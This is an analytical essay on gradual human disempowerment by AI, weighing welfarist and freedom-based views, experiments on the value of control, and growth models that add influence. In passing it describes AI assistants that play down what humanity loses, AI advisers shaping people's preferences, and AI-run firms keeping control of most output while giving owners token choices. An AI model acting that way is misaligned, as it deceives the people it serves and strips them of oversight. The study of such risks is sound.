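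Welfarists and those who value influence for its own sake would still disagree about people who don't mind losing it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson describes a future that he thinks might be the strongest case for the danger, although he doubts it will happen. People come to feel that AI systems may as well pursue their own preferences some of the time, even when those preferences achieve nothing of value. Most people choose assistants that play down what humanity is losing. A measure of utility based on what people want at the time would show no loss, because their preferences would have changed as they lost influence. A welfarist could instead use the preferences people would have with full information, but someone would have to work out what those are.

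### The case for handing decisions to AI

Davidson himself thinks that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it "could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". He uses "aligned AI" to mean systems that reliably serve people's interests and tell them the truth. He compares human decision-makers in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions. He expects people to do almost none of the work or the deciding, and thinks this would be good. He judges the decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted.

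In the running example, refusing could be costly. If the owners in Economy A insisted on making investment decisions themselves and wasted a tenth of output, they would lose 200 units a year, more than half of what they consume. In the real world, bad decisions about medicine or war also kill people.

Much of this is compatible with the case for influence. Sen distinguishes direct control, where people make the choices themselves, from effective power, where others act as those people would have chosen and do so for that reason. Police who prevent muggings increase the freedom of residents who never give them an order. Pettit likewise says people can let an arrangement run by itself and still control it, provided they would change it if it stopped serving them. Davidson says a handover could increase people's effective control, and he expects them to keep wealth or formal office and use it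 with advice from truthful systems. The hundred people could delegate every investment decision and still live in Economy A.

However, the two standards Davidson mentions can conflict. Sen describes doctors who respect an unconscious patient's refusal of a treatment, even though they think this makes recovery less likely. A decision-maker who aimed only at what was good for the patient would give the treatment, while one who aimed at what the patient would have wanted would withhold it. People who agree that a more competent AI system should decide may therefore be recommending very different systems.

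A welfarist also has to decide whether people should be able to take control back. An irrevocable handover would stop them from overruling good decisions by mistake. But if the system turned out to be badly misaligned, they would have no remedy. Let p be the chance of that, G the yearly gain from preventing mistaken interventions, and L the yearly loss if people can't correct a bad system. Giving up the power to intervene is worthwhile only if

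(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G ÷ (G + L)

If mistaken interventions would lose people 10 units a year and a bad system would lose them all 350 units they consume, p must be below about 2.8 per cent. This calculation gives no value to influence itself. It supports delegation in general, but an irrevocable handover only when people have very good evidence that the system is safe or when their own interventions would cause large losses.

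### One person's influence and everyone's

Almost nobody today has much effect on a large economy, so people may seem to have little influence to lose. One household that switches to oat milk barely changes what farmers plant. An ordinary voter in a national election scores close to zero on power indices, which measure how often a single vote decides the result. Even added up across a hundred million people, such small losses might seem to amount to almost nothing.

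But losses of influence don't add up in this way. Suppose the hundred shareholders vote 60 to 40 for the hospitals. Taking the vote away from any one of them wouldn't change the result, because the remaining votes would still decide it, so each person's loss looks like zero. If all of them lost the vote, no hospitals would get built.

Sen makes a similar point in the Dewey Lectures, which Alkire quotes. Many liberties can't be exercised individually, so effective power may have to be judged by what all or nearly all members of a group would have chosen. Clean air is an example, since nobody can choose it just for themselves.

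Groups can have this kind of power without constantly meeting and campaigning. The philosopher G. A. Cohen complained that Sen had an "athletic" picture of the good life and undervalued simply being looked after. Pettit answers that governments often respect people's preferences because they fear the reaction if they don't. Activists may also speak for people who stay at home, and some rules make governments suffer from their own bad laws. All three could disappear in Economy B while each resident's daily life stayed the same.

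The objection succeeds against people who value influence as a personal achievement, the feeling of having made a difference to the economy, because they can't say that most people would lose much of it. Workers who can threaten to leave an employer are an exception, because they have some individual bargaining power and could lose it. For most other purposes, the case for influence has to be about what people can do together.

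Collective influence also harms some people, because it gives the majority power over the minority. The 40 shareholders who voted against the hospitals still have to help pay for them.

### Whether influence can grow

Growth can give everyone more food but may not be able to give everyone more power, because leaders need people to lead. The economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional when people value them because they are scarce. In his chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy everybody's desire for leadership positions.

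Pagano and Vatiero (2018), in *Positional goods and legal orderings*, connect this with the structure of law. One person can have a legal claim only if someone else has a duty, and can have a legal power only if it can alter someone else's legal position. In *Money as a Positional Good and Global Power Asymmetries*, Dymski (2006) discusses Pagano's earlier work and similarly writes that actions that raise some people's power reduce that of others.

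Competition for position can also leave everyone worse off. Pagano and Vatiero describe two workers who each choose between a safe job and a dangerous one that pays more. If the safe job is worth 10 and the dangerous one is worth 8 after allowing for the risk, but workers also care about earning more than each other, the one who earns more gains 3 and the other loses 3.

| | Friday takes the safe job | Friday takes the dangerous job |
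|---|---|---|
| Robinson takes the safe job | Both get 10 | Robinson gets 7, Friday gets 11 |
| Robinson takes the dangerous job | Robinson gets 11, Friday gets 7 | Both get 8 |

Each worker does better by taking the dangerous job, whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with 8, and neither earns more than the other. Shareholders could waste money in the same way, by paying for ever more persuasive AI advisers whose efforts cancel out.

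Control over one's own life, by contrast, can grow for one person without shrinking for another. If the hundred people can all paint their walls whatever colour they like, nobody's control reduces anyone else's. Each right does impose a duty on the neighbours to leave the walls alone, as Pagano and Vatiero's argument implies, but that duty is a small burden unless the neighbours mind other people's choices as much as Prude does. Sen's example of a basic freedom that can grow is the ability to avoid an early death, which some people can gain without others losing it. Sri Lanka expanded its medical services and began distributing free or subsidised food in the 1940s, and over that decade its death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand.

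Influence over the economy has features of both. Shares of influence must add up to 100 per cent, so if AI systems gain some, people lose some. But the amount people can direct may still grow:

| | Earlier economy | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units people can direct | 100 | 2,000 | 350 |
| Share of output | 100% | 100% | 17.5% |

People in Economy B direct 350 units, three and a half times as much as people did in the earlier economy, so anyone who says they have lost influence since then means their share of the total. That share matters when the firms' 1,650 units could affect the people's 350, for example by using up land or electricity that people need. If the two never interacted, it would be harder to see why the share should matter so much.

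People can also lose influence without anybody gaining it. The firms in Economy B might keep buying computers because each fears falling behind the others, even though no manager, human or AI, wants the result. Restoring people's influence would then take nothing from anyone, but it would take something from AI systems if they held the power and had interests that count morally.

### What decides between Economy A and Economy B

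The positions disagree about a case in which people are content and will remain so. The argument that people may need influence later does not apply here.

| Position | Is Economy B worse than A? | Is the goodwill economy worse than A? | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare is people's standard of living | No | No | Only what people receive matters |
| Welfare is the satisfaction of all preferences | Only if people mind | Only if people mind | A loss that nobody minds is not a loss |
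| Sen's view | Yes | Not on the conditions he states | Having alternatives is valuable in itself |
| Pettit's view | Yes | Yes | Nobody's choices should depend on another's favour |

Learning more about the economies would not move anyone from one row to another. A welfarist who discovered that the owners in Economy B secretly resent their position would change their verdict, but would still judge by welfare alone.

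The contented owners are the best test of these premises. Pettit's example of the prisoner makes it hard to believe that people can recover their freedom just by wanting less of it. But a prisoner's life is bad in many other ways, and we can easily mistake our concern about those for concern about freedom. The owners in Economy B have long lives, plenty of leisure and five times as much to consume, so it is much less obvious that they need sympathy.

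Without the assumption that people will stay content, all four positions can prefer Economy A, because people who might want to change course later have a reason to keep the ability to do so. The positions disagree when keeping that ability means giving up a lot of consumption. Suppose keeping control over the 1,650 units meant consuming 3 units a person instead of 3.5. Those who value influence only for its results would give up no more than the protection is worth. Those who also value it for itself might give up more, and some experiments on the value of control find that people do give up money to make a decision themselves.

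## Estimating what people would give up to keep control

Economists often have to value things that nobody sells separately, such as clean air or a quiet street. They offer people a choice between the thing and money, and adjust the amount of money until people have no preference. If an owner in Economy A would be equally happy with 3 units of consumption a year and control over the firms, or with 3.5 units and no control, then control is worth half a unit a year to that owner.

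This price can be either willingness to pay, the most someone would give up to have control, or willingness to accept, the least they would take to part with it. Both can mix instrumental and intrinsic value. Suppose the owner expects control to produce hospitals worth 0.3 units a year to them. Only the other 0.2 units can reflect the value of control itself. Ordinary welfare economics already covers the 0.3, so most experiments are designed to isolate the 0.2.

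### Keeping authority when delegating would pay

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, showed that people hold on to authority even when it costs them money. Most of their 504 subjects were students in Zurich. In each round, two players, a principal and an agent, had to settle on one of 36 cards. One card paid the principal 40 points, and another paid the agent 40. A third, which was face up, paid each of them 10, and the rest paid nothing. Both players could spend points for a chance to learn which card was which. Before this search began, the principal could hand authority to the agent, and whoever held authority made the final choice.

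In two of the four main versions, the agent's favourite card also paid the principal 35 points. Principals therefore lost little by giving up authority, and agents searched harder when they had authority. A principal who cared only about money should always have delegated in these versions, but principals delegated in only 35.5 per cent of rounds in one and 42.7 per cent in the other. Those who delegated earned 30 and 45 per cent more, respectively, than those who didn't.

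Low expectations of agents' effort don't explain why principals kept authority. By the principals' own forecasts of that effort, delegating would have earned them more in 68 per cent of the cases where they kept authority in one version and 92 per cent in the other. Principals became somewhat more willing to delegate with practice. In a variant with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, they delegated 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half.

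Principals seemed to particularly dislike being overruled. Some delegated, found their own best card, and then saw the agent choose a different one. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had found nothing, although the agent's card paid both groups the same. When the researchers made overruling impossible, the delegation rate was 67.1 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent in a similar game that allowed it.

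Fehr and colleagues think regret explains this, because an overruled principal knows what they would have won by keeping control. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about people who have lost control but are content. The owners in Economy B already get the investment plan they would have picked, so they have nothing to regret.

### Finding the point of indifference

The card game shows that people will lose money to keep authority, but not how much they would be willing to lose. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to measure this. A principal and an agent each choose a risky project and how much effort to put into it. An effort of 40, for example, gives a 40 per cent chance of success. The principal also states the minimum effort the agent must make for the principal to delegate. At that minimum, the principal should find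 keeping control and giving it up equally attractive.

The principal later puts a value on two lotteries. Without the principal knowing it, one has the payoffs and odds of keeping control, and the other has those of delegating at the stated minimum. Nobody decides anything in the lotteries, so any difference in value between them should be the price of the decision itself. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, give a made-up example:

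| | Chance of success | Principal gets if it succeeds | Principal gets if it fails | Principal's value for the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping control | 50% | 195 | 75 | 140 |
| Delegating | 40% | 190 | 100 | 160 |

This principal values the delegation lottery 20 points more than the other, but was indifferent between the two options when one of them came with control. Control must therefore have been worth 20 points to the principal. The lotteries also pay a second person whatever the agent would have received, so generosity towards the agent can't explain the 20-point difference.

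Bartling and his co-authors found that their Swiss subjects valued the delegation lotteries about 17 per cent more on average. The premium was larger when more money was at stake. It was also larger when the principal's and agent's interests were closer, which is surprising because the principal then has less to fear from delegating.

Another experiment involved no conflict of interest. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people choose whether a prize would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Participants had already estimated how likely each answer was to be right. If they had always chosen the answer they thought more likely to be right, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time.

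Researchers can also use this design to estimate how much money people would give up to keep control. With a prize of $20, someone who bets on their own 50 per cent chance instead of a partner's 55 per cent gives up $1 in expected winnings. In a 2012 draft covering 108 participants at the University of Delaware, Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant would give up $0.62 to $1.19, or 8 to 15 per cent of what they earned from these bets.

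However, most people may not be willing to pay anything for control. In the draft's more cautious estimate, which covers 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule, 45 would give up nothing for control, 18 would pay to have it, and 6 would pay to avoid it. Overconfidence accounted for about two-thirds of the participants' excess bets on themselves. An economist who saw only the bets, and not the participants' estimates, would have mistaken much of this overconfidence for a desire for control.

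### Whether people want power or independence

People might pay for a decision right because they like choosing, because they like deciding for others, or because they don't want others deciding for them. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, define these motives in terms of freedom, power and interference. People have freedom when their own preferences affect what they get, and power when their preferences affect what someone else gets. They experience interference when someone else's preferences affect what they get. Like influence, all three depend on what would have happened if someone had wanted something different.

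Their experiment paired 244 students in Cologne. In a typical round, one card paid the first player 75 points and another paid 25. If the first player had the right to choose, they would take the 75. If the second player had the right, they would choose without knowing which card the first player preferred, so the first player would have an even chance of getting 75 or 25. The right was therefore worth 25 points to a first player who didn't mind risk.

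The first player bid for the right, and a computer then drew a price between 1 and 100. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the player paid that price and received the right. Since the bid didn't affect the price, players did best by bidding what the right was worth to them.

Some people would bid more than 25 to avoid the gamble, so the researchers also measured each person's dislike of risk. Even after allowing for this, people overbid by about 20 per cent of the stake, or 10 points when the cards paid 75 and 25.

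In some rounds, the first player's choice did not affect the second player's payoff, so winning the right gave no power. Bids in these rounds did not differ significantly from bids in the others. In another version, the winner received a single card that always paid the higher amount, so winning left the player no choice and only prevented the other player from interfering. People overbid by about as much as before. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people pay to avoid interference, and that few pay for freedom or power.

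The evidence against freedom as a motive is weaker than this suggests. The study reports that a wish to avoid interference best explains the bids of 56 to 77 per cent of participants. But the 56 per cent comes from versions of the game in which avoiding interference and gaining freedom had the same effect on bids, and the 77 per cent comes from the single-card version, which had only 22 bidders in this analysis. Players who fitted the interference model overbid by about 19 points on average. The comparison between versions was too imprecise to rule out that freedom accounted for 8 or 9 of those points.

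Ferreira and colleagues reached a different answer by repeating the Bartling experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. One was a person and another was a simple computer program. In the third version, the program decided on behalf of a person who did nothing but receive the agent's earnings. They reasoned that the value of control has these parts:

- With a human agent: self-reliance + power + independence
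- With a program acting for a passive person: self-reliance + power
- With a program alone: self-reliance

Self-reliance here means wanting to carry out one's own decision. Subtracting the third value from the second gives the value of power, and subtracting the second from the first gives the value of independence from other people. In both countries, subjects placed a significant value on control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. They were willing to pay to keep a decision even when a program with no preferences would otherwise make it.

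The timing of the decision may explain part of the disagreement. In the French and Japanese experiment, principals chose a project and an effort level before the experiment determined whether their plan would go ahead. In the Cologne experiment, players bid before they knew which card they wanted, so they did not yet have a plan to keep.

Neither experiment found much desire for power, but Pikulina and Tergiman found in *Preferences for Power* that a substantial fraction of people accept a lower payoff to determine what somebody else gets, even though they gain nothing else from it. *Allure of Power* (2025) explains that every subject made a decision, chance determined whose decision counted in each pair, and the players never learned whose it was. So nobody could have been paying for status or gratitude.

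These results can be reconciled, because the bidders in Cologne never learned what the other player wanted, so they could help or hurt that player only by accident. Pikulina and Tergiman found that people value power more when they directly determine others' outcomes, and that its value depends on how much discretion they have. So some people probably want power over others, but only if they can use it knowingly.

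| Experiment | Size of the effect | Motive it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and colleagues | Principals delegated in 35.5% and 42.7% of rounds when they should always have done so | Dislike of being overruled |
| Bartling and colleagues | Delegation lotteries valued about 17% more | Not separated |
| Owens and colleagues | 8–15% of expected earnings given up | Control over one's own payoff |
| Neri and Rommeswinkel | About 20% of the stake | Dislike of interference |
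| Ferreira and colleagues | Significant in France and Japan | Self-reliance |
| Pikulina and Tergiman | A substantial fraction of people pay | Power over others |

What people would lose in Economy B depends on why they want control. People who only dislike being subject to somebody else's wishes may not mind AI managers that have no wishes of their own. People who want to carry out their own decisions would mind losing control to a machine as well as to a person. A desire for power over others is harder to satisfy in any economy because it is positional.

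### Handing decisions to algorithms

The program in the French and Japanese experiment chose its effort at random, so people had no reason to trust its judgement. They might feel differently about a capable AI system. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, by the economists Silvia Lübbecke and Wendelin Schnedler, looks at whether people want to be the author of a result as well as influence it. In a 2019 version, they report that about a fifth of their subjects rejected interference.

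The published version of *Don't patronize me!* connects this to forecasting research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the prediction.

This could make delegation much easier, because people would get most of the benefit of a better forecaster while still feeling involved. It could also make it easy to take away people's influence. If a small adjustment is enough to satisfy people, the firms in Economy B could let shareholders make minor decisions, such as the colour of the data centres, and keep control of the 1,650 units. An experiment that measured only whether people accepted the arrangement would not detect this loss of influence.

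### Evidence from votes and workplaces

Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law, which allows a test with higher stakes. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with a survey of more than 6,000 residents. For each additional point, the share of people who gave their life satisfaction the top rating was about 3 percentage points higher.

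Direct democracy might make people happier because it produces better policies, in which case its value would be instrumental. To check this, Frey and Stutzer later studied foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but mostly can't vote. Foreigners' life satisfaction rose much less with direct democracy than citizens' did, which suggests that citizens also value being able to take part.

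Economists can turn such a result into a price by asking how much extra income would raise satisfaction by the same amount. Suppose a point of direct democracy adds 0.1 to life satisfaction, and each unit of log income adds 0.4. Then the point is worth a rise in log income of 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, or about 28 per cent more income. If the true effect of log income is 0.8, the price falls to about 13 per cent. These prices therefore depend heavily on the estimated effect of income, which is hard to measure.

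The Swiss result may also reflect culture. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have less direct democracy, and people who speak different languages may answer questions about happiness differently. David Dorn and colleagues re-examined the question in 2008 with newer data and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction.

In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants to a call centre choices between jobs with different wages and working arrangements. The average applicant would give up 20 per cent of their wages to avoid having the employer set their schedule at a week's notice, but most wouldn't give up anything to set their own hours.

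Mas and Pallais found that applicants mainly wanted to avoid working evenings and weekends, so most of the 20 per cent reflects the value of better hours rather than of control itself. It therefore differs from the dislike of interference in the Cologne experiment, despite the apparent similarity. The figure also concerns workers' control over their own timetables, and they might value a say in what the company does quite differently.

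### From small stakes to a whole economy

In Cologne, 12 points were worth 1 euro, so the typical premium was less than 1 euro. Neri and Rommeswinkel fitted two versions of their model to the bids. In the first, the premium is about 11 points whatever the stake, and in the second it is about 20 per cent of the stake. In the main versions of the game, each was the best fit for almost the same number of players. Their predictions are fairly close for the experiment's stakes of 30 to 100 points. For a stake of 10,000 points, however, the first predicts a premium of about 1 euro and the second predicts about 167 euros.

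Even if the premium is a constant percentage, the analyst has to decide what to take a percentage of. If it is a percentage of each person's consumption of 3.5 units, the 8 to 15 per cent from the quiz experiment means each person would give up 0.28 to 0.53 units a year. If it is a percentage of each person's share of the investment, which is 16.5 units, the 20 per cent from Cologne means giving up 3.3 units, or nearly everything the person consumes.

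The experiments also measure control that one person can exercise alone, whereas the owners in Economy A control the firms together. Suppose each owner would give up 0.5 units a year to keep that collective control. If a single vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the outcome, its instrumental value to its owner is 0.005 units. A manager could then buy all 100 votes for 1 unit by offering 0.01 units for each. Each sale would be sensible for the owner making it, but together the owners would lose control that they valued at 50 units.

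Owners who value their vote for its own sake might refuse the manager's offer. However, the manager needs only 51 votes, and by the quiz experiment's cautious estimate, 45 of 69 people would give up nothing for control. A better survey would ask owners what they would accept if everyone else sold too. But even that survey couldn't stop people from selling separately, which is one reason to ban the sale of votes.

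Wealth also affects the answers. Suppose everyone would give up a tenth of their consumption for influence, and half of them consume 1 unit a year while the other half consume 6. The poorer people would offer 0.1 units and the richer ones 0.6. Adding up the offers would make a richer person's influence count six times as much as a poorer person's, although both would give up the same share of their consumption. An analyst could give the poorer group more weight, but the choice of weights would then determine much of the result.

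Willingness to pay has an upper limit too. The hundred people in Economy B consume 350 units, so if they have nothing else to offer, they can't pay more than that for control of the firms, however much they value it. Willingness to accept has no such limit, and people usually ask more for something they already have than they would pay to get it. An owner might pay 0.5 units to gain control in Economy B but demand 5 to give it up in Economy A. An analyst choosing between these prices has to decide whether people were entitled to control.

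### Prices and consumer sovereignty

Measuring influence by willingness to pay assumes that people are the best judges of what influence is worth to them, which is half of consumer sovereignty. This is doubtful when people have adapted to losing influence or an AI adviser has shaped what they want. The contented owners in Economy B might offer nothing for control, and that figure wouldn't show whether they don't need it or stopped hoping for it years ago.

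When people pay to keep control, an analyst still has to decide which of their reasons to respect. Owens and his co-authors say that people are clearly worse off when they lose money through overconfidence, but may not be when they give it up because they really prefer control. Regret is harder to classify, because someone who keeps authority to avoid feeling foolish later may be protecting their welfare or making an expensive mistake.

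The experiments still create a problem for anyone who measures welfare by people's choices but counts only consumption. If choices measure welfare, control has value whenever people knowingly give up consumption to keep it, and some of them do. Those who think influence matters in itself can't rely on the amounts people give up to measure its value, unless they accept that influence becomes worthless once people stop wanting it.

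## Adding influence to a growth model

Most long-run forecasts of what AI will do to living standards count only consumption. They come from growth models, which are sets of equations describing how output, investment and consumption change over time. Economists can add influence to these models in several ways, but each requires numbers that nobody has measured.

### What the standard model maximises

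In the textbook version, a single representative household stands for the whole population. It chooses how much to consume at each date, C, to make

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt

as large as possible. Here u(C) is the utility of consumption at time t, ρ is the rate at which the household discounts the future, and the integral adds up all future dates. Whatever the household consumes is no longer available to invest:

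change in capital = Y − C − δK

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and δ is the fraction that wears out each year.

In the standard model, the household owns the capital, and nobody disputes its ownership or ignores its wishes. If it wants to consume more and invest less, investment falls. The model therefore describes Economy A. It can't produce Economy B, because it contains no firm that could refuse the household's wishes.

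A current example is the analysis of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which doesn't. AI systems eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

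Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A converts computing power into output. Q grows without limit and H doesn't, so people's contribution becomes a tiny part of the total.

A welfare criterion appears only where Restrepo works out how much computing power should go to science instead of production. He discounts future utility, and finds that the best long-run share for science is

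g ÷ (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

where g is the growth rate of computing power, β is how quickly discoveries get harder to make, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If g is 20 per cent, ρ is 2 per cent, and β and γ are both 1, the answer is about 48 per cent. The formula has no term for who owns the computers or who decides how to use them, so it gives 48 per cent whether a hundred shareholders vote for that share or their managers impose it.

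Restrepo's argument that workers as a group can't lose also takes rights for granted. He reasons that people could always set up a zone without AGI and live as before, so total wages can't fall below their old level. He acknowledges that this fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land, but adds that people would still be better off because they own those resources too. Yet his examples of bottleneck work include decision-making and policing, so AI systems would help enforce the property rights that the model assumes.

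Restrepo raises the loss of people's importance in his closing discussion. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". He treats this loss as a question of meaning and purpose, and it doesn't affect the welfare calculation.

### Assumptions that AI could break

In February 2026, Kulveit criticised economists for carrying such assumptions into their work on advanced AI. An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and he considers solving the equations easy compared with deciding what to leave out. Simplifications that work for an economy of people may fail once AI systems can own things, spend money and make decisions.

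Kulveit gives several examples. Economists usually take property rights as given, but a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or a company runs, and it lasts only while the state can and will enforce it. Economists also assume people's preferences are fairly stable. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what the child wants, often just by pointing out consequences. Models of competition assume that someone can count the competitors, which is difficult if an AI system can copy itself or merge with another.

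Kulveit also estimates the combined effect of such doubts. If ten assumptions could each reverse a conclusion, and the usual view of each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that every conclusion depends on all ten. If a conclusion depended on only two, the chance that both are right would be 36 per cent.

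One reader replied that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a falling labour share of income, don't obviously fail if some AI systems are consumers. This is a good defence of the forecasts, but it doesn't support the further claim that people will be better off, which depends on who receives the output and what they can do with it.

Economists can also reply that a model is narrow by design. Kulveit accepts this, provided they mark clearly where the model stops applying. He objects when people cite narrow analyses as general predictions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* is careful in this respect, since it openly leaves preferences and market structure unspecified to compare many policies. It finds that whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains makes no difference to inequality within a country. This is correct for the distribution of income but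 may be wrong for influence, because a government can bargain with foreign investors who want its citizens as customers, whereas an AI economy may not need those customers.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) already extends the welfare criterion with a parameter for whether AI systems' own consumption counts. At 0, AI is only a tool, and any resources it diverts to its own ends are a pure loss. At 1, AI systems are humanity's legitimate successors, and even a collapse of human consumption could be acceptable if they gain enough from it. If some of the 1,650 units served the managers' own ends, a value of 1 could make Economy B better than Economy A. The parameter determines whose welfare counts but doesn't measure how much influence people have.

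### Influence in the utility function

The simplest extension gives people utility from influence as well as from consumption:

u = ln c + w ln s

Here c is consumption per person, s is the share of all spending that people can direct, and w is how much they care about that share. If w is 0.1, a 1 per cent fall in s is about as bad as a 0.1 per cent fall in consumption.

People in the earlier economy directed all spending, so s was 1. It is still 1 in Economy A, where utility rises by ln 5, or 1.61, whatever the value of w. In Economy B, consumption also rises fivefold, but s falls to 350 ÷ 2,000 = 0.175. The change in utility is

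ln 5 + w ln 0.175 = 1.61 − 1.74w

This is zero when w is about 0.92. Economy B is still better than the earlier economy if people care less than that about influence, and worse if they care more.

| w | Change in utility in Economy B | Consumption that would be as good with full control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.61 | 3.5 units |
| 0.1 | +1.44 | 2.9 units |
| 0.5 | +0.74 | 1.5 units |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0.7 units |
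| 1.5 | −1.01 | 0.3 units |

Nobody knows the value of w for a whole economy. If people would give up 8 to 15 per cent of their consumption to avoid this loss, as participants in the quiz experiment did with their expected earnings, w would be only about 0.05 to 0.09. Even a value that low could affect a decision. If keeping control meant consuming 3 units a person instead of 3.5, keeping it would be worthwhile for any w above about 0.09.

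In a growth model, s changes over time. Suppose output grows at a rate g, people's consumption grows more slowly, at g_c, and people direct nothing except their consumption. Then s falls at a rate of g − g_c, and utility rises only if

w < g_c ÷ (g − g_c)

If output grew at 10 per cent a year and consumption at 3 per cent, w would have to be below about 0.43. If output grew at 30 per cent instead, w would have to be below 0.11. Under this formula, faster growth that people neither receive nor control therefore makes them worse off.

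Some people will find that result odd. If AI firms built data centres on Mars that never affected anyone on Earth, s would fall and the formula would record a loss. An economist who found this absurd could measure influence by the amount of spending that people direct instead of the share. In the running example, that amount rises from 100 to 350 units in Economy B, so influence would add 1.25w to utility instead of subtracting 1.74w. In Economy A, it rises to 2,000 and adds 3w. Economy A is better than Economy B on either measure, but people in Economy B have lost influence compared with the past only if it is measured by share.

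The logarithm also matters for the endpoint Kulveit and colleagues describe, where almost all economic activity serves AI operations, such as calculations that people can't understand and have no use for. As s approaches zero, ln s falls without limit, so if w is above zero, no fixed level of consumption could make up for the lost influence. If utility contained w × s instead, losing all influence would lower it by at most w, and the break-even value in Economy B would rise from 0.92 to about 1.95.

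This extension suits welfarists who count every preference, because it includes people's wish for influence in their utility. It doesn't satisfy anyone who thinks that influence matters even for people who no longer want it, because w is zero for those people. It also doesn't capture Pettit's concern about depending on someone's goodwill. In the goodwill economy, the managers do whatever the shareholders ask, so s is 1, as in Economy A.

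### Influence as protection

Someone who cares only about consumption can still value influence as a safeguard. Suppose that in Economy B, people's claims to output fail with probability h each year, perhaps because the courts stop enforcing shareholders' rights. If they fail, consumption falls permanently to a tenth of its original level, or 0.07 units per person.

Let V be the value of living in Economy B compared with staying in the earlier economy for ever, and let r be the discount rate. Until their claims fail, people are better off by ln 5 a year. Afterwards they are worse off by ln 10 a year for ever, which has a present value of −ln 10 ÷ r at the moment of failure. So

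rV = ln 5 + h(−ln 10 ÷ r − V)

The left side is the yearly return on V. The right side is this year's gain, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the change in value that failure would bring. Setting V to zero gives the risk that cancels the whole gain:

h = r ln 5 ÷ ln 10

With a discount rate of 2 per cent, h is about 1.4 per cent a year, which means people's claims have an even chance of failing within about 50 years.

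| Yearly risk that claims fail | Constant, safe consumption that would be as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 units |
| 0.1% | 2.9 units |
| 0.5% | 1.6 units |
| 1% | 0.95 units |
| 1.4% | 0.7 units |
| 2% | 0.5 units |

If people could cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent by keeping control of the firms, that would be worth about as much as tripling their safe consumption.

The 1.4 per cent figure depends on all of its assumptions. A discount rate of 1 per cent would halve it. If consumption fell only to half its original level, people could tolerate a risk of about 4.6 per cent a year. Combining the two extensions, with w at 0.1 and s staying at 0.175 after people's claims fail, gives a break-even risk of about 1.2 per cent.

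The shape of the utility function has an even larger effect. Jones (2023) shows this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, using a model where AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ set to 2, extra consumption loses value faster, and the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with a 57 per cent gain in consumption and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the best policy under either utility function is not to use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

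The break-even risk for Economy B reacts in the same way. For any utility function,

h = r × (yearly gain before failure) ÷ (yearly loss after it)

With γ at 2, we can write utility as −1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of its original level. The gain from a fivefold rise is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the loss from a fall to a tenth is 10 − 1 = 9. The break-even risk drops from 1.4 per cent to about 0.18 per cent a year. Even unlimited consumption would raise the break-even risk only to 0.22 per cent, because the gain could never exceed 1.

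However, 0.18 per cent is probably too low. Jones adds a constant to utility so that a year of life in the United States, where consumption averages about $40,000 a person, is worth six times a year's consumption. With that constant and γ at 2, living on $4,000 a year would be worse than being dead, but many people who live on that much would disagree. If the earlier economy resembled the United States and we treated the fall as no worse than death, the break-even risk would be about 0.27 per cent.

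Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build a similar risk into the standard growth model by multiplying utility at each date by the probability that humanity has survived until then. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the risk couldn't be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human work, unless utility could rise without limit.

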